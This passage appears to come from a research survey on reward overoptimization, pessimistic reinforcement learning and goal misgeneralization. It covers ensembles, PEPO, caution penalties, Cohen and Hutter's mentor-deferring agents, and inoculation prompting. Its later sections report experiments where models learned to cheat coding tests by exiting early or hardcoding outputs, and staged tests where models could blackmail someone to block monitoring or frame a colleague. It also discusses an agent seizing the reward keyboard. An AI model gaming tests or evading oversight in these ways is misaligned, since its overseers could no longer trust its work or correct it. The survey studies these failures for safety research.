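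As in planning for the worst reward function, an arbitrary zero point can distort the result. People's comparisons reveal only differences between answers to the same prompt, so one reward model could score every answer 5 points lower than the others do and fit the data equally well. The lowest score would then probably come from that model every time. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the reward model's training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair toward zero.

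### Ensembles of reward models and of policies

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on dialogue and summarization. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five times. The reward models' accuracy on held-out data varied by only about a percentage point. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time.

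Combining reward models helped. In one test, the system chose among several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared its choice with a summary from the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the mean of five models from the same pretraining run and 90% for the mean of five from different pretraining runs.

The choice of rule mattered less. The mean usually performed best or close to it, and the minimum generally did worse than the other rules, although the cautious rules did slightly better when the reward models were small. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging different models, and pessimism added little. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum can do badly because it discards every score except the lowest.

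Pessimism is also possible without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons. It inverts the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, so any policy π implies a reward of β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for each answer y, up to a constant for each prompt. A policy can overoptimize this implied reward too.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, propose a pessimistic version called PEPO. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and give each answer the lowest reward that any of them implies. Apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, this makes an answer's final probability proportional to the lowest probability that any policy gives it. Here is an example with two policies and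 three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Second policy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Lower of the two | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PEPO | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Averaging the two policies would make C the most likely answer, but PEPO favors B, on which they agree. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so PEPO draws one from a single policy. It accepts that answer with probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies gives it, divided by the probability given by the policy it was drawn from. In the example, PEPO accepts 60% of draws. It accepts fewer when the policies disagree more, so Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation in their larger experiments, combining the policies token by token.

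They tested the method on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. With ordinary DPO, the policy's win rate against its starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. With PEPO, it rose and leveled off if there were enough policies (three for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and two for the 7-billion-parameter models). PEPO's highest win rate was 76.1% with the Llama model and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. The strongest rival method, which is also pessimistic but assumes knowledge of how the answers in the data were produced, reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Adding too many policies made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy had less data to learn from.

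Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose typical answers the data cover, even if other answers are missing from the data. But the proof applies only when the prompts and answers form a finite table and the number of examples is large compared with the table's size. It doesn't apply to neural networks that must generalize from one prompt to another.

### Errors that every member shares

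If every reward model in an ensemble overrates an answer by the same amount, the mean, the minimum and the effective reward all rise by that amount, while the variance stays the same. For example, if every model gives a long, empty answer a score of 1, the adversary cannot choose a lower score.

Eisenstein and colleagues documented such errors in 2023, even in ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. In the dialogue data, about 8% of answers contained lists, with similar shares among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the ensemble, the policy used lists in roughly half of its answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, the summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on individual reward models showed similar tendencies. The researchers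 suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well in borderline cases, but that far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no rule for combining the scores can solve this problem. Suppose that each of J judges makes an error c + u, where c is the same for all of them and u is independent for each. Then

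variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement between judges = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges shrinks the second term of the first equation but not Var(c), and c doesn't appear in the disagreement. No other calculation on the scores could reveal c either, because the judges would give the same scores if the answers really were better by c.

Searching through more answers makes the problem worse. Afrin and Shihab give a bound on how far the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality. When the system picks the best of K candidates, this bound grows in proportion to √(log K), so going from 2 candidates to 32 multiplies it by about 2.2.

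They also measured how independent real judges are. In one test, the mean of four judges was only about as reliable as the mean of 1.5 independent ones. In another, five judges scored 32 answers that a very small language model had written to each of 120 grade-school math problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and choosing the one with the highest minimum score did so for 10.8%, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean, but the model solved so few problems that the test could only have detected large differences.

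Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the one that would result from training on the average over all reward models of that kind. Adding reward models therefore moves the policy toward the correct result if that average is correct, and toward a biased one if the models share a bias.

Statistical confidence intervals have a related limit. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, rank candidate answers by the lower end of an interval around each estimated reward. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in the data. But they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which can make a learner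 confident and wrong, as in the previous section.

Finding an error that the ensemble's reward models share requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as an exact check of a math answer, but most requests to a language model have no answer key. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so developers who relied on different judges could reach quite different conclusions.

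### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Eisenstein and colleagues recommended methods that measure how far an answer lies from the training data, since an answer can be unfamiliar even when every reward model gives it a high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, ICLR 2026) applies this idea to best-of-N selection.

They take the features T that a reward model computes partway through its layers. They then train a second, smaller network P to predict those features on ordinary answers from the language model, which requires no human ratings. The second network should predict well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones. The system then selects the answer with the highest value of

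r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name "caution" refers to an older technique called curiosity, which gives an agent extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They trained the second network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but also tested it on harder math problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

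| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and also improved the best result. On the other two benchmarks, the system did better when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model's score. The researchers attribute this to the problems being much harder than those the reward model was trained on, which led it to give high scores to answers that only looked good.

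The penalty works only if the second network predicts the reward model's features poorly on unusual answers. When a random network's features replaced the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. A larger second network predicted the features more accurately but led to slightly worse selections, because its predictions were also accurate on unusual answers.

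In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 answers to a question about laundry was long, methodical and wrong. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. Yu and colleagues think it stood out because it ignored the required format for the final answer. The same penalty could also reject a correct solution written in an unusual way. It might also miss the overuse of lists. With lists in 8% of the training answers, no single list looks unusual, even if the policy uses lists in half of its answers.

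Miao and colleagues apply a similar penalty during reinforcement learning. They train a reward model whose internal representation discards information irrelevant to people's preferences. In experiments with four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked answers lay far from ordinary ones in this representation. They penalize that distance and prove that doing so is equivalent to a pessimistic training objective within the representation.

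*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training reasoning models more conservatively on fixed data, so that they stay closer to their starting point, amplified reward hacking when training continued on their own new answers. This happened when the hacking involved answers unlike the reward model's training data. The finding contradicts developers' common assumption that a conservative first stage also makes the policy behave more safely in the second.

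### What counts as success

In these experiments, a method succeeds if optimizing against a learned or implied reward does less damage to some other measure of quality on the prompts tested. A successful method improves the system's output, but best-of-N selection does not change the language model itself, so it does not change any goal the model has learned.

RLHF and PEPO do change the policy. If the policy stops writing padded answers on the test prompts, it may have learned to help users, or only to write what this evaluator rates highly. As with the maze agents, we could tell which only by testing it in situations where the two goals lead to different answers.

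## Pessimism about the world and the reward together

A designer may be wrong about both the dynamics and the reward, and then needs an uncertainty set that covers both. The boundary between the two depends partly on notation.

### Writing one kind of uncertainty as the other

Suppose that a step earns a reward r, and that the designer knows only that r lies between a and b. We can replace the next state with two copies, identical except that arriving at one pays b and arriving at the other pays a. If the agent arrives at the first copy with probability

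p = (r − a)/(b − a)

its expected reward for the step is pb + (1 − p)a, which equals r. On a scale from 0 to 10, a reward of 4 becomes a 40% chance of arriving at the copy that pays 10. All the rewards are now fixed and known, and the designer is unsure of a transition probability instead. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a related result. For any Markov process with random rewards on its transitions, there is another on a larger set of states that has fixed rewards on the states and the same sequence of returns.

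Uncertainty about the dynamics can also be translated into uncertainty about the reward. In the river example, a slip probability between 0.05 and 0.3 is equivalent to a bridge that never fails but gives a reward of between 7 and 9.5. In longer problems, a slip also affects where the agent goes next, so we would have to treat each complete policy as a single action with an unknown reward, which is correct but rarely practical.

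How well an agent is protected therefore depends on which possibilities the set contains, whatever the designer calls them. A robust MDP leaves the goal undetermined because its set normally contains no world in which the coin and the far end give different rewards. If the designer added such worlds by copying the states and giving the copies different rewards, robust planning would take them into account.

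A reward function is usually unknown but fixed, which links the worst cases in different states. In the earlier example of red and blue ground, exactly one color is harmful. After translation, red ground leads to a penalty state with probability c and blue ground with probability 1 − c. These probabilities must sum to 1, so the correct uncertainty set is not rectangular. A rectangular adversary could set both to 1, so the robust Bellman equation could make the agent too cautious.

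Translating reward uncertainty into transition uncertainty can make the problem harder to solve by hiding its structure. Grand-Clément shows that with known dynamics and a finite list of possible reward functions, the original problem is a linear program.

The translation can also give the agent extra information. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never sees its rewards can guarantee a return of 5 by always choosing at random, while one that sees them can guarantee 9.5 by trying one action and then sticking with whichever one is rewarded. In the translated problem, the rewarded and unrewarded copies are different states, so the agent can tell from the state it reaches whether it was rewarded. A trained policy often receives no rewards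 at deployment, and a faithful translation would have to hide from it which copy it has reached.

If transitions and rewards are both uncertain, the expected reward for a step involves products of two unknowns, the chance of reaching a state and the reward for reaching it. Grand-Clément proves that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can then be NP-hard, although the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular. In the proof, which Grand-Clément found with the help of ChatGPT, the adversary spreads probability over the points of a network, and the reward at each point is minus the total probability on its neighbors. The worst case is −1 + 1/k, where k is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and finding k is NP-hard. Most papers on joint uncertainty assume that rewards don't depend on the next state, which removes the difficulty.

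### An agent with a set of world-models

Cohen and Hutter represent uncertainty about the world and about the reward in a single set of world-models. Each model takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, together with the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Two models may differ on how the world works, what earns reward, or both. The set must be countable, but it can include every computable environment.

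The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. If M is the resulting set, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over ν in M of V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted return of π in world-model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it has to consider less probable models.

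As an illustration, suppose that the river agent has three models at deployment, when the coin is on the near bank:

| World-model | Probability | Value of picking up the coin | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the far end earns reward | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Getting the coin earns reward | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The bank collapses if the agent moves | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two models predicted every training reward equally well, so the evidence has not changed their relative probabilities. With β = 0.5, the agent keeps only the first model and takes the detour. With β = 0.8, it keeps the first two and picks up the coin, which has a worst case of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the detour. With β = 0.95, it keeps all three, and both plans have a worst case of 0.

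When every plan has a worst case of 0, the agent lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designers trust. The agent also defers when the mentor seems likely to do better. To decide, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. This way, the agent learns about actions it would have been too pessimistic to try.

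### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

The performance theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the actual rewards always exceed some positive minimum. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the agent's policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's in the limit and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

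The safety theorem concerns unprecedented events. An event here is any set of histories that end in an action, such as those in which the agent has just opened a floodgate. The theorem assumes that the agent's models are all those that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and that the true environment is one of them. A program must also be able to recognize the event within somewhat tighter limits. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event, without the mentor choosing the action, is then at most

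(1 − β)/w

where w is the prior probability of a "doom" model. This model matches the true environment until the event happens, and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event happens, the doom model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no observation can count against it relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the doom model is very likely to stay in the agent's set. Causing the event then has a worst case of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers.

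Designers don't need to define the event, or even to have thought of it, which answers Cohen and Hutter's objection to robust MDPs. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If the doom model has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β above 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act for a while first helps, because it raises the probability of both the true environment and the doom model.

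The guarantee covers only the action that completes the event. In another example from Cohen and Hutter, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually become 99% certain that the choices are biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor made them all. The safety theorem also applies to this event, so with β close enough to 1, the mentor almost always makes the choice that finally convinces the observer, although the agent's earlier choices created the bias.

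In an online summary of Cohen and Hutter's work, Cohen adds that taking an action that will eventually cause a disaster is itself an event. The theorem can cover this event too, but only if it is simple enough to compute, and it may be much harder to compute than the disaster.

The same pessimism can guard against a misunderstood reward. Suppose operators type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied, and in another, on which keys someone presses. An ordinary reward-maximizer that considers the second model likely enough would try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set would expect little reward from seizing it, since the first model predicts that the operators would be dissatisfied. Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough here than for a formal guarantee against human extinction, but this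 argument is informal.

Nobody can run this agent on realistic problems. It would have to update a potentially infinite collection of world-models, each of which may depend on the entire history, and find the policy whose worst case over an unlimited future is best. Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a simpler agent that maximizes its average expected reward across world-models, rather than the minimum. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. Once the agent expects good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new could raise its reward only a little but could lower it a great deal.

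The agent defers to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% probability that all future rewards will be −L is enough to make it defer. It also occasionally follows a randomly chosen mentor to explore, and does this less and less often.

Unlike the 2020 agent, this one has a guaranteed rate of learning. Over the first T steps, the number on which it does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows no faster than roughly T^(2/3). Its safety guarantee also doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. The agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event and C is a constant, so each extra bit of program length doubles the required L.

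The new agent is still uncomputable. It also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a result beyond the mentors' abilities as it would a disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. They call for experiments to find out whether some value of L makes the agent both safe and useful.

### Training inside an adversary's world

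In *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen describes a more practical scheme that approximates the minimum over world-models with a trained adversary. The adversary learns a world-model from data the agent collects in the real world. It makes the agent's rewards in that model as low as it can while keeping the model's prediction error within a set margin of the best available model's. The agent then trains inside this model, which Cohen calls Adversaryland. A wider margin makes the agent more pessimistic, as a higher β did.

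The closest implemented method to the proposal is *RAMBO-RL* (2022), an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of data. It alternates between improving a policy and adjusting a learned model of the environment to lower that policy's value. Engineers can therefore already train a policy against an adversarial model, but RAMBO-RL was designed to cope with errors in the learned model, and it doesn't show which goal a policy acquires. Cohen reports no experiment, and apparently no one has published a test of the full proposal.

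Cohen's central claim is that novel actions are "in-distribution", because the agent can try them in Adversaryland. Suppose lying always led to minimal reward in the training data. The most likely world-model may still predict that people will punish only the lies they can recognize. The adversary can choose a different model, in which every lie leads to minimal reward. The agent can then try lies too subtle for any human to detect, and learn that they also lead to minimal reward. Cohen makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

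Pessimism about the world and the reward together would change the problem of goal misgeneralization. Regret-based training can amplify situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but only if the designers have made those situations available. An adversary with a flexible world-model might invent them.

The claim is stronger for new actions than for new circumstances. If nobody has ever taken an action, the data contain little evidence about its consequences, so the adversary is fairly free to choose them. But the agent doesn't control the position of the river coin. Suppose the coin was at the far end in all 1,000 training episodes. If the adversary's model puts it elsewhere with a small probability m in each episode, the model's total logarithmic loss rises by about 1,000m. With a margin of 1, the adversary can move the coin in only about one episode in a thousand. It could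 instead propose a model in which the coin moves only from the next episode onward, which would fit the past data perfectly. Whether the margin allows this depends on how heavily the loss penalizes complicated models.

Moving the coin also gives the agent no evidence about which goal is right. Both goals fit the training rewards, so the adversary can use either. As in the earlier planning problem with two goals, the most cautious policy is to pick up the coin half the time. An agent can learn to hedge between the two goals in Adversaryland, but it would need more evidence from the designer to favor the intended one.

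### Three conditions for the argument

Cohen and Hutter's theorem assumes that the doom model is in the set, but a trained adversary has to discover something like it. The adversary's world-model may also have learned little about unusual behavior. *From Word to World* (2025), which used language models as world-models for text-based tasks, found that training them only on expert behavior was not enough when agents behaved differently. Training on data from a mixture of agents helped. The adversary's model must represent misconduct well enough for the adversary to penalize it, but needn't predict its effects accurately.

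Cohen applies pessimism to a related problem, in which an AI system watches a diamond through a camera and learns from human labels to report whether the diamond is still there. Like the code-judging system described earlier, it may learn to predict human answers instead of the truth. Cohen suggests using many such systems and raising the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. As with ensembles of reward models, this fails if all the systems share an error, so at least one must have learned to report the truth.

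Pessimism also requires observed rewards that are consistent with harmful acts being punished. Cohen considers it easy to provide data in which lying is always punished. That is plausible for questions with known answers, but human raters may reward lies that they fail to notice. Suppose that 20 lies in the data earned normal rewards. A model in which lies are almost always punished might give each of those rewards a probability of 1%, which adds about 4.6 to the error per lie, or 92 in total. The adversary could use this model only with a margin of about 92, and a margin that large would also let it propose many unrelated disasters.

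Finally, the policy trained in Adversaryland is a learned network, so it may do well there for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. For example, it might avoid lying only when it detects some feature of simulated episodes, like the language model that answered or refused depending on a question's label. Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent instead replans at each step, so its behavior follows directly from its set of models.

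Even without such a split, imagined outcomes can differ from real ones. In one experiment in *From Word to World*, shopping agents used a world-model to check purchases before making them, but allowing more checks did not always raise their success rate. The paper attributes this to repeated checking, which changed the agents' behavior and made the model match the real environment less closely. An agent can learn from trying a novel action in Adversaryland, but what it learns still depends on its inductive bias and on how closely the simulation resembles the world.

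### The cost of caution

Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, assessed the 2020 agent in response to Cohen's summary. Shah thought people underrated the point that avoiding existential catastrophe may require only that AI systems don't take extreme, high-impact actions in new situations, and that risk aversion is one way to achieve this. But Shah doubted that a method with no knowledge of human values could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Cohen had already conceded that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human.

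The adversary's freedom makes it useful, but if it can find a plausible way for every action to end badly, the agent has no reason to act. Cohen replies that more training data would leave the adversary with no plausible way to make some courses of action end badly, and that an agent with a mentor can reach at least the mentor's level. The performance theorem supports this for the idealized agent, but not for a policy trained against an adversary.

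Cohen also suggests making an agent pessimistic only about certain questions. With a set of known truths and lies, designers could make it pessimistic about whether it is lying and let it use ordinary averages for everything else. It wouldn't have to guard against the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays, to use Cohen's example, and this should greatly reduce the paralysis. But the designers would have to name the dangers in advance, while the 2020 theorem also covered dangers nobody had thought of.

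Designers could also penalize complicated world-models more heavily, which would make it harder for the adversary to propose implausible disasters. They could then use a narrower margin, as long as the disasters they fear are simple enough to fit within it.

If the agent is still too cautious, Cohen regards this as a graceful failure compared with a catastrophe. That is reasonable for a system that can safely decline a task, but less so for one that runs out of acceptable actions while controlling a moving vehicle. Such a system would need a mentor who could take over in time.

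## Whether caution about a reward estimate reaches the policy's own goal

The difference between Cohen and Hutter's replanning agent and a policy trained in Adversaryland matters for every method of being cautious about rewards.

Caution about a reward estimate requires some representation of uncertainty about the reward, such as a set of candidate reward functions, a posterior or an ensemble of reward models. A planner uses this representation whenever it chooses an action. For a trained policy, the representation only supplied scores during training, and policies with quite different goals may have earned the same scores. The reward estimate therefore doesn't determine the policy's goal, even if the estimate is cautious or correct.

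### The same doubt in a planner and in a policy

Suppose the river designer can't tell whether the goal should be the coin or the far end. With the coin on the near bank, a maximin planner that considers both goals picks it up half the time. Now suppose the designer trains a policy instead, and scores every training episode by whichever goal gives the lower value. The coin is always at the far end in training, so the two goals never disagree:

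min{R(coin), R(far end)} = R(coin) = R(far end)

The cautious reward gives the policy the same scores that a designer with no doubts would have given it. Two training runs with the same random seed, one with the cautious reward and one without, would therefore produce the same network. At deployment the policy may go for the coin or the far end, depending on its inductive bias, but its training did not teach it to hedge.

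Best-of-N selection falls between a planner and a trained policy. A cautious reward model selects the final answer at deployment, but only from answers the policy generates.

### What the critic valued and what the actor did

The CoinRun agent provides the most direct evidence that a policy can part ways with a learned estimate of value. Langosco and colleagues trained it with an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses the moves and a critic estimates future reward from the same screen. In its simplest form, training makes a move more likely when the following quantity is positive, and less likely when it is negative:

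δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the move, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after it. So the critic's estimates shape the actor during training, but the actor can play without them afterward.

The researchers first examined what the critic had learned to value by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. When they mapped which parts of the image most affected the output, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. Although the critic was trained on correct rewards, it had learned to value the end of the level instead of the coin.

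The actor's goal differed from what the critic valued. If the two had matched, the actor would have stopped at the permeable end wall described earlier, or come back to it, but it ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that a mismatch between actor and critic could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

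That last point is an inference, since this critic was wrong. The actor had also never encountered a permeable wall in training, where episodes ended at the coin, so it had received no signal about what to do beyond one. The critic estimates future reward, so it is not quite a reward model, and nobody had made it pessimistic. But the experiment shows that the two components can generalize differently after learning from the same rewards. Making the critic more cautious after training would not have stopped any of the 114 runs.

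### One training signal, several dispositions

With language models, researchers can keep the training signal fixed and vary the documents a model is trained on beforehand. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models act as dispatchers who choose one of five ships for a trade route. A dispatcher might maximize profit ("Coin") or follow a code of seven rules ("Charter"). The researchers first trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about one kind of dispatcher or the other, a stage called midtraining. They then fine-tuned the copies on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

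In later tests where the motives conflicted, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time, and the other, which had read about profit, maximized it 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with either motive, so what the models had learned earlier determined which motive they acted on.

Earlier training had less influence in another of their experiments, which used Gemma-4-26B-A4B. After supervised fine-tuning, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34% over a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and all the models chose profit in a small majority of cases. The task was still ambiguous, so the reward did not favor profit, and changing the training method was enough to change the outcome.

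Even changing the prompts in the training examples can affect what a model learns. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behavior, train on the same responses, and leave the instruction out afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the model later answered in English, though still often in capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

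Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. Two resemble goal misgeneralization, because the training answers were correct but the data left out cases that would have shown the model its mistake. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings, so the model learned to rate such reviews highly. In the other, users who proposed solutions to math problems were always right, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Suitable prompts reduced both errors, but the method was sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

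Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning, also depends on context. The effect can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Tan and colleagues studied three other datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual tastes in art. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the models still learned the narrow behavior but became far less misaligned elsewhere. For insecure code, a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the code's flaws gave no protection.

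These were supervised experiments, in which the model imitates given responses. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a comparison with reinforcement learning, building on a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by hardcoding the expected outputs. They then measured misalignment with automated audits and two staged scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone to block a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The reward function was the same in three versions of the training:

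- Models that simply learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, with scores from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs.
- Models whose training prompts described cheating as acceptable also learned to cheat, but their scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to.
- Models that had first read about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior became the most misaligned, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

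The third group is especially relevant because these models endorsed the view in the documents before reinforcement learning, even under adversarial questioning, so asking them about cheating would have suggested that they were safe to train. Part of their higher misalignment score came from the blackmail test, where they already scored higher before reinforcement learning, but they were still the most misaligned group when the researchers excluded that test.

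Jose and Stastny note that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a replication and found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models they tested. The starting model also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

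### Hidden behavior

A model that passes ordinary tests after inoculation may still misbehave in other contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when models trained on their own responses or on examples with written reasoning.

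Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't enter at deployment. This worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment. Where it worked, the model kept the behavior, but triggering it required inputs that nobody could supply. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive a suppressed behavior more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to its state during training. This is a correlation, observed for two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

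The prompt experiments are therefore better evidence about when a model displays a disposition than about whether it has one. They still support the argument. If training with the same responses or the same reward function can produce a model that behaves well in most contexts or in only a few, then improving the reward estimate can't be enough to determine how the model will behave. The direct test would be to make a reward model pessimistic and then measure the resulting goal, which none of these experiments did.

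### When caution changes what training reinforces

Critics of this argument can point out that rewards shape policies. If a pessimistic reward model stops overrating padded answers, training will reinforce padding less, and the policy's goal may shift away from length and toward substance. The dispatcher experiment shows how sensitive a learned motive can be to a small change in the training data. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples with ones that favored the opposite motive, Charter-following in the Charter model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the Coin model fell from 92% to 46%.

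Pessimism can have this effect only if the candidate rewards disagree somewhere in training. Suppose that 2% of the river episodes have the coin on the near bank. In those episodes, the two plans would earn the following scores:

| Reward used in training | Picking up the coin | Taking the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Far end only | 0 | 8 |
| Coin only | 10 | −2 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | −2 |

A designer who wrongly rewarded reaching the far end would teach the policy to leave the coin. The cautious reward favors picking it up by a margin of 2, compared with 12 for the correct reward, so caution pushes the policy toward the correct behavior. But standing still also earns 0 under both goals, and the policy might learn to do that.

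As in planning, the result also depends on each goal's arbitrary zero point. If the far-end goal gives 0 for success and −10 for failure, training on the cautious reward produces a policy that leaves the coin. A pessimistic signal can improve a learned goal as any other signal can, by scoring the policy in situations that distinguish the goals, but the designer's doubt about the reward doesn't become part of the policy.

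Rewarding correct outcomes may also reinforce bad reasons for reaching them. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged the model to pass the tests by any means, and it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers discarded every solution that cheated and fine-tuned the model on the rest, without that prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more than it had before fine-tuning, and nearly as much as a model trained in the ordinary way only on cheating solutions.

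The likely cause was the written reasoning that came with the honest solutions. Half of it mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. Training rewarded the model for thinking about the tests, and this had more effect than the honest answers did. With GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot, the same training reduced cheating, though by less than training with the original prompt did. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why current frontier models cheat. Still, a reward model that scores only final answers, however cautiously, may miss part of what the policy is learning.

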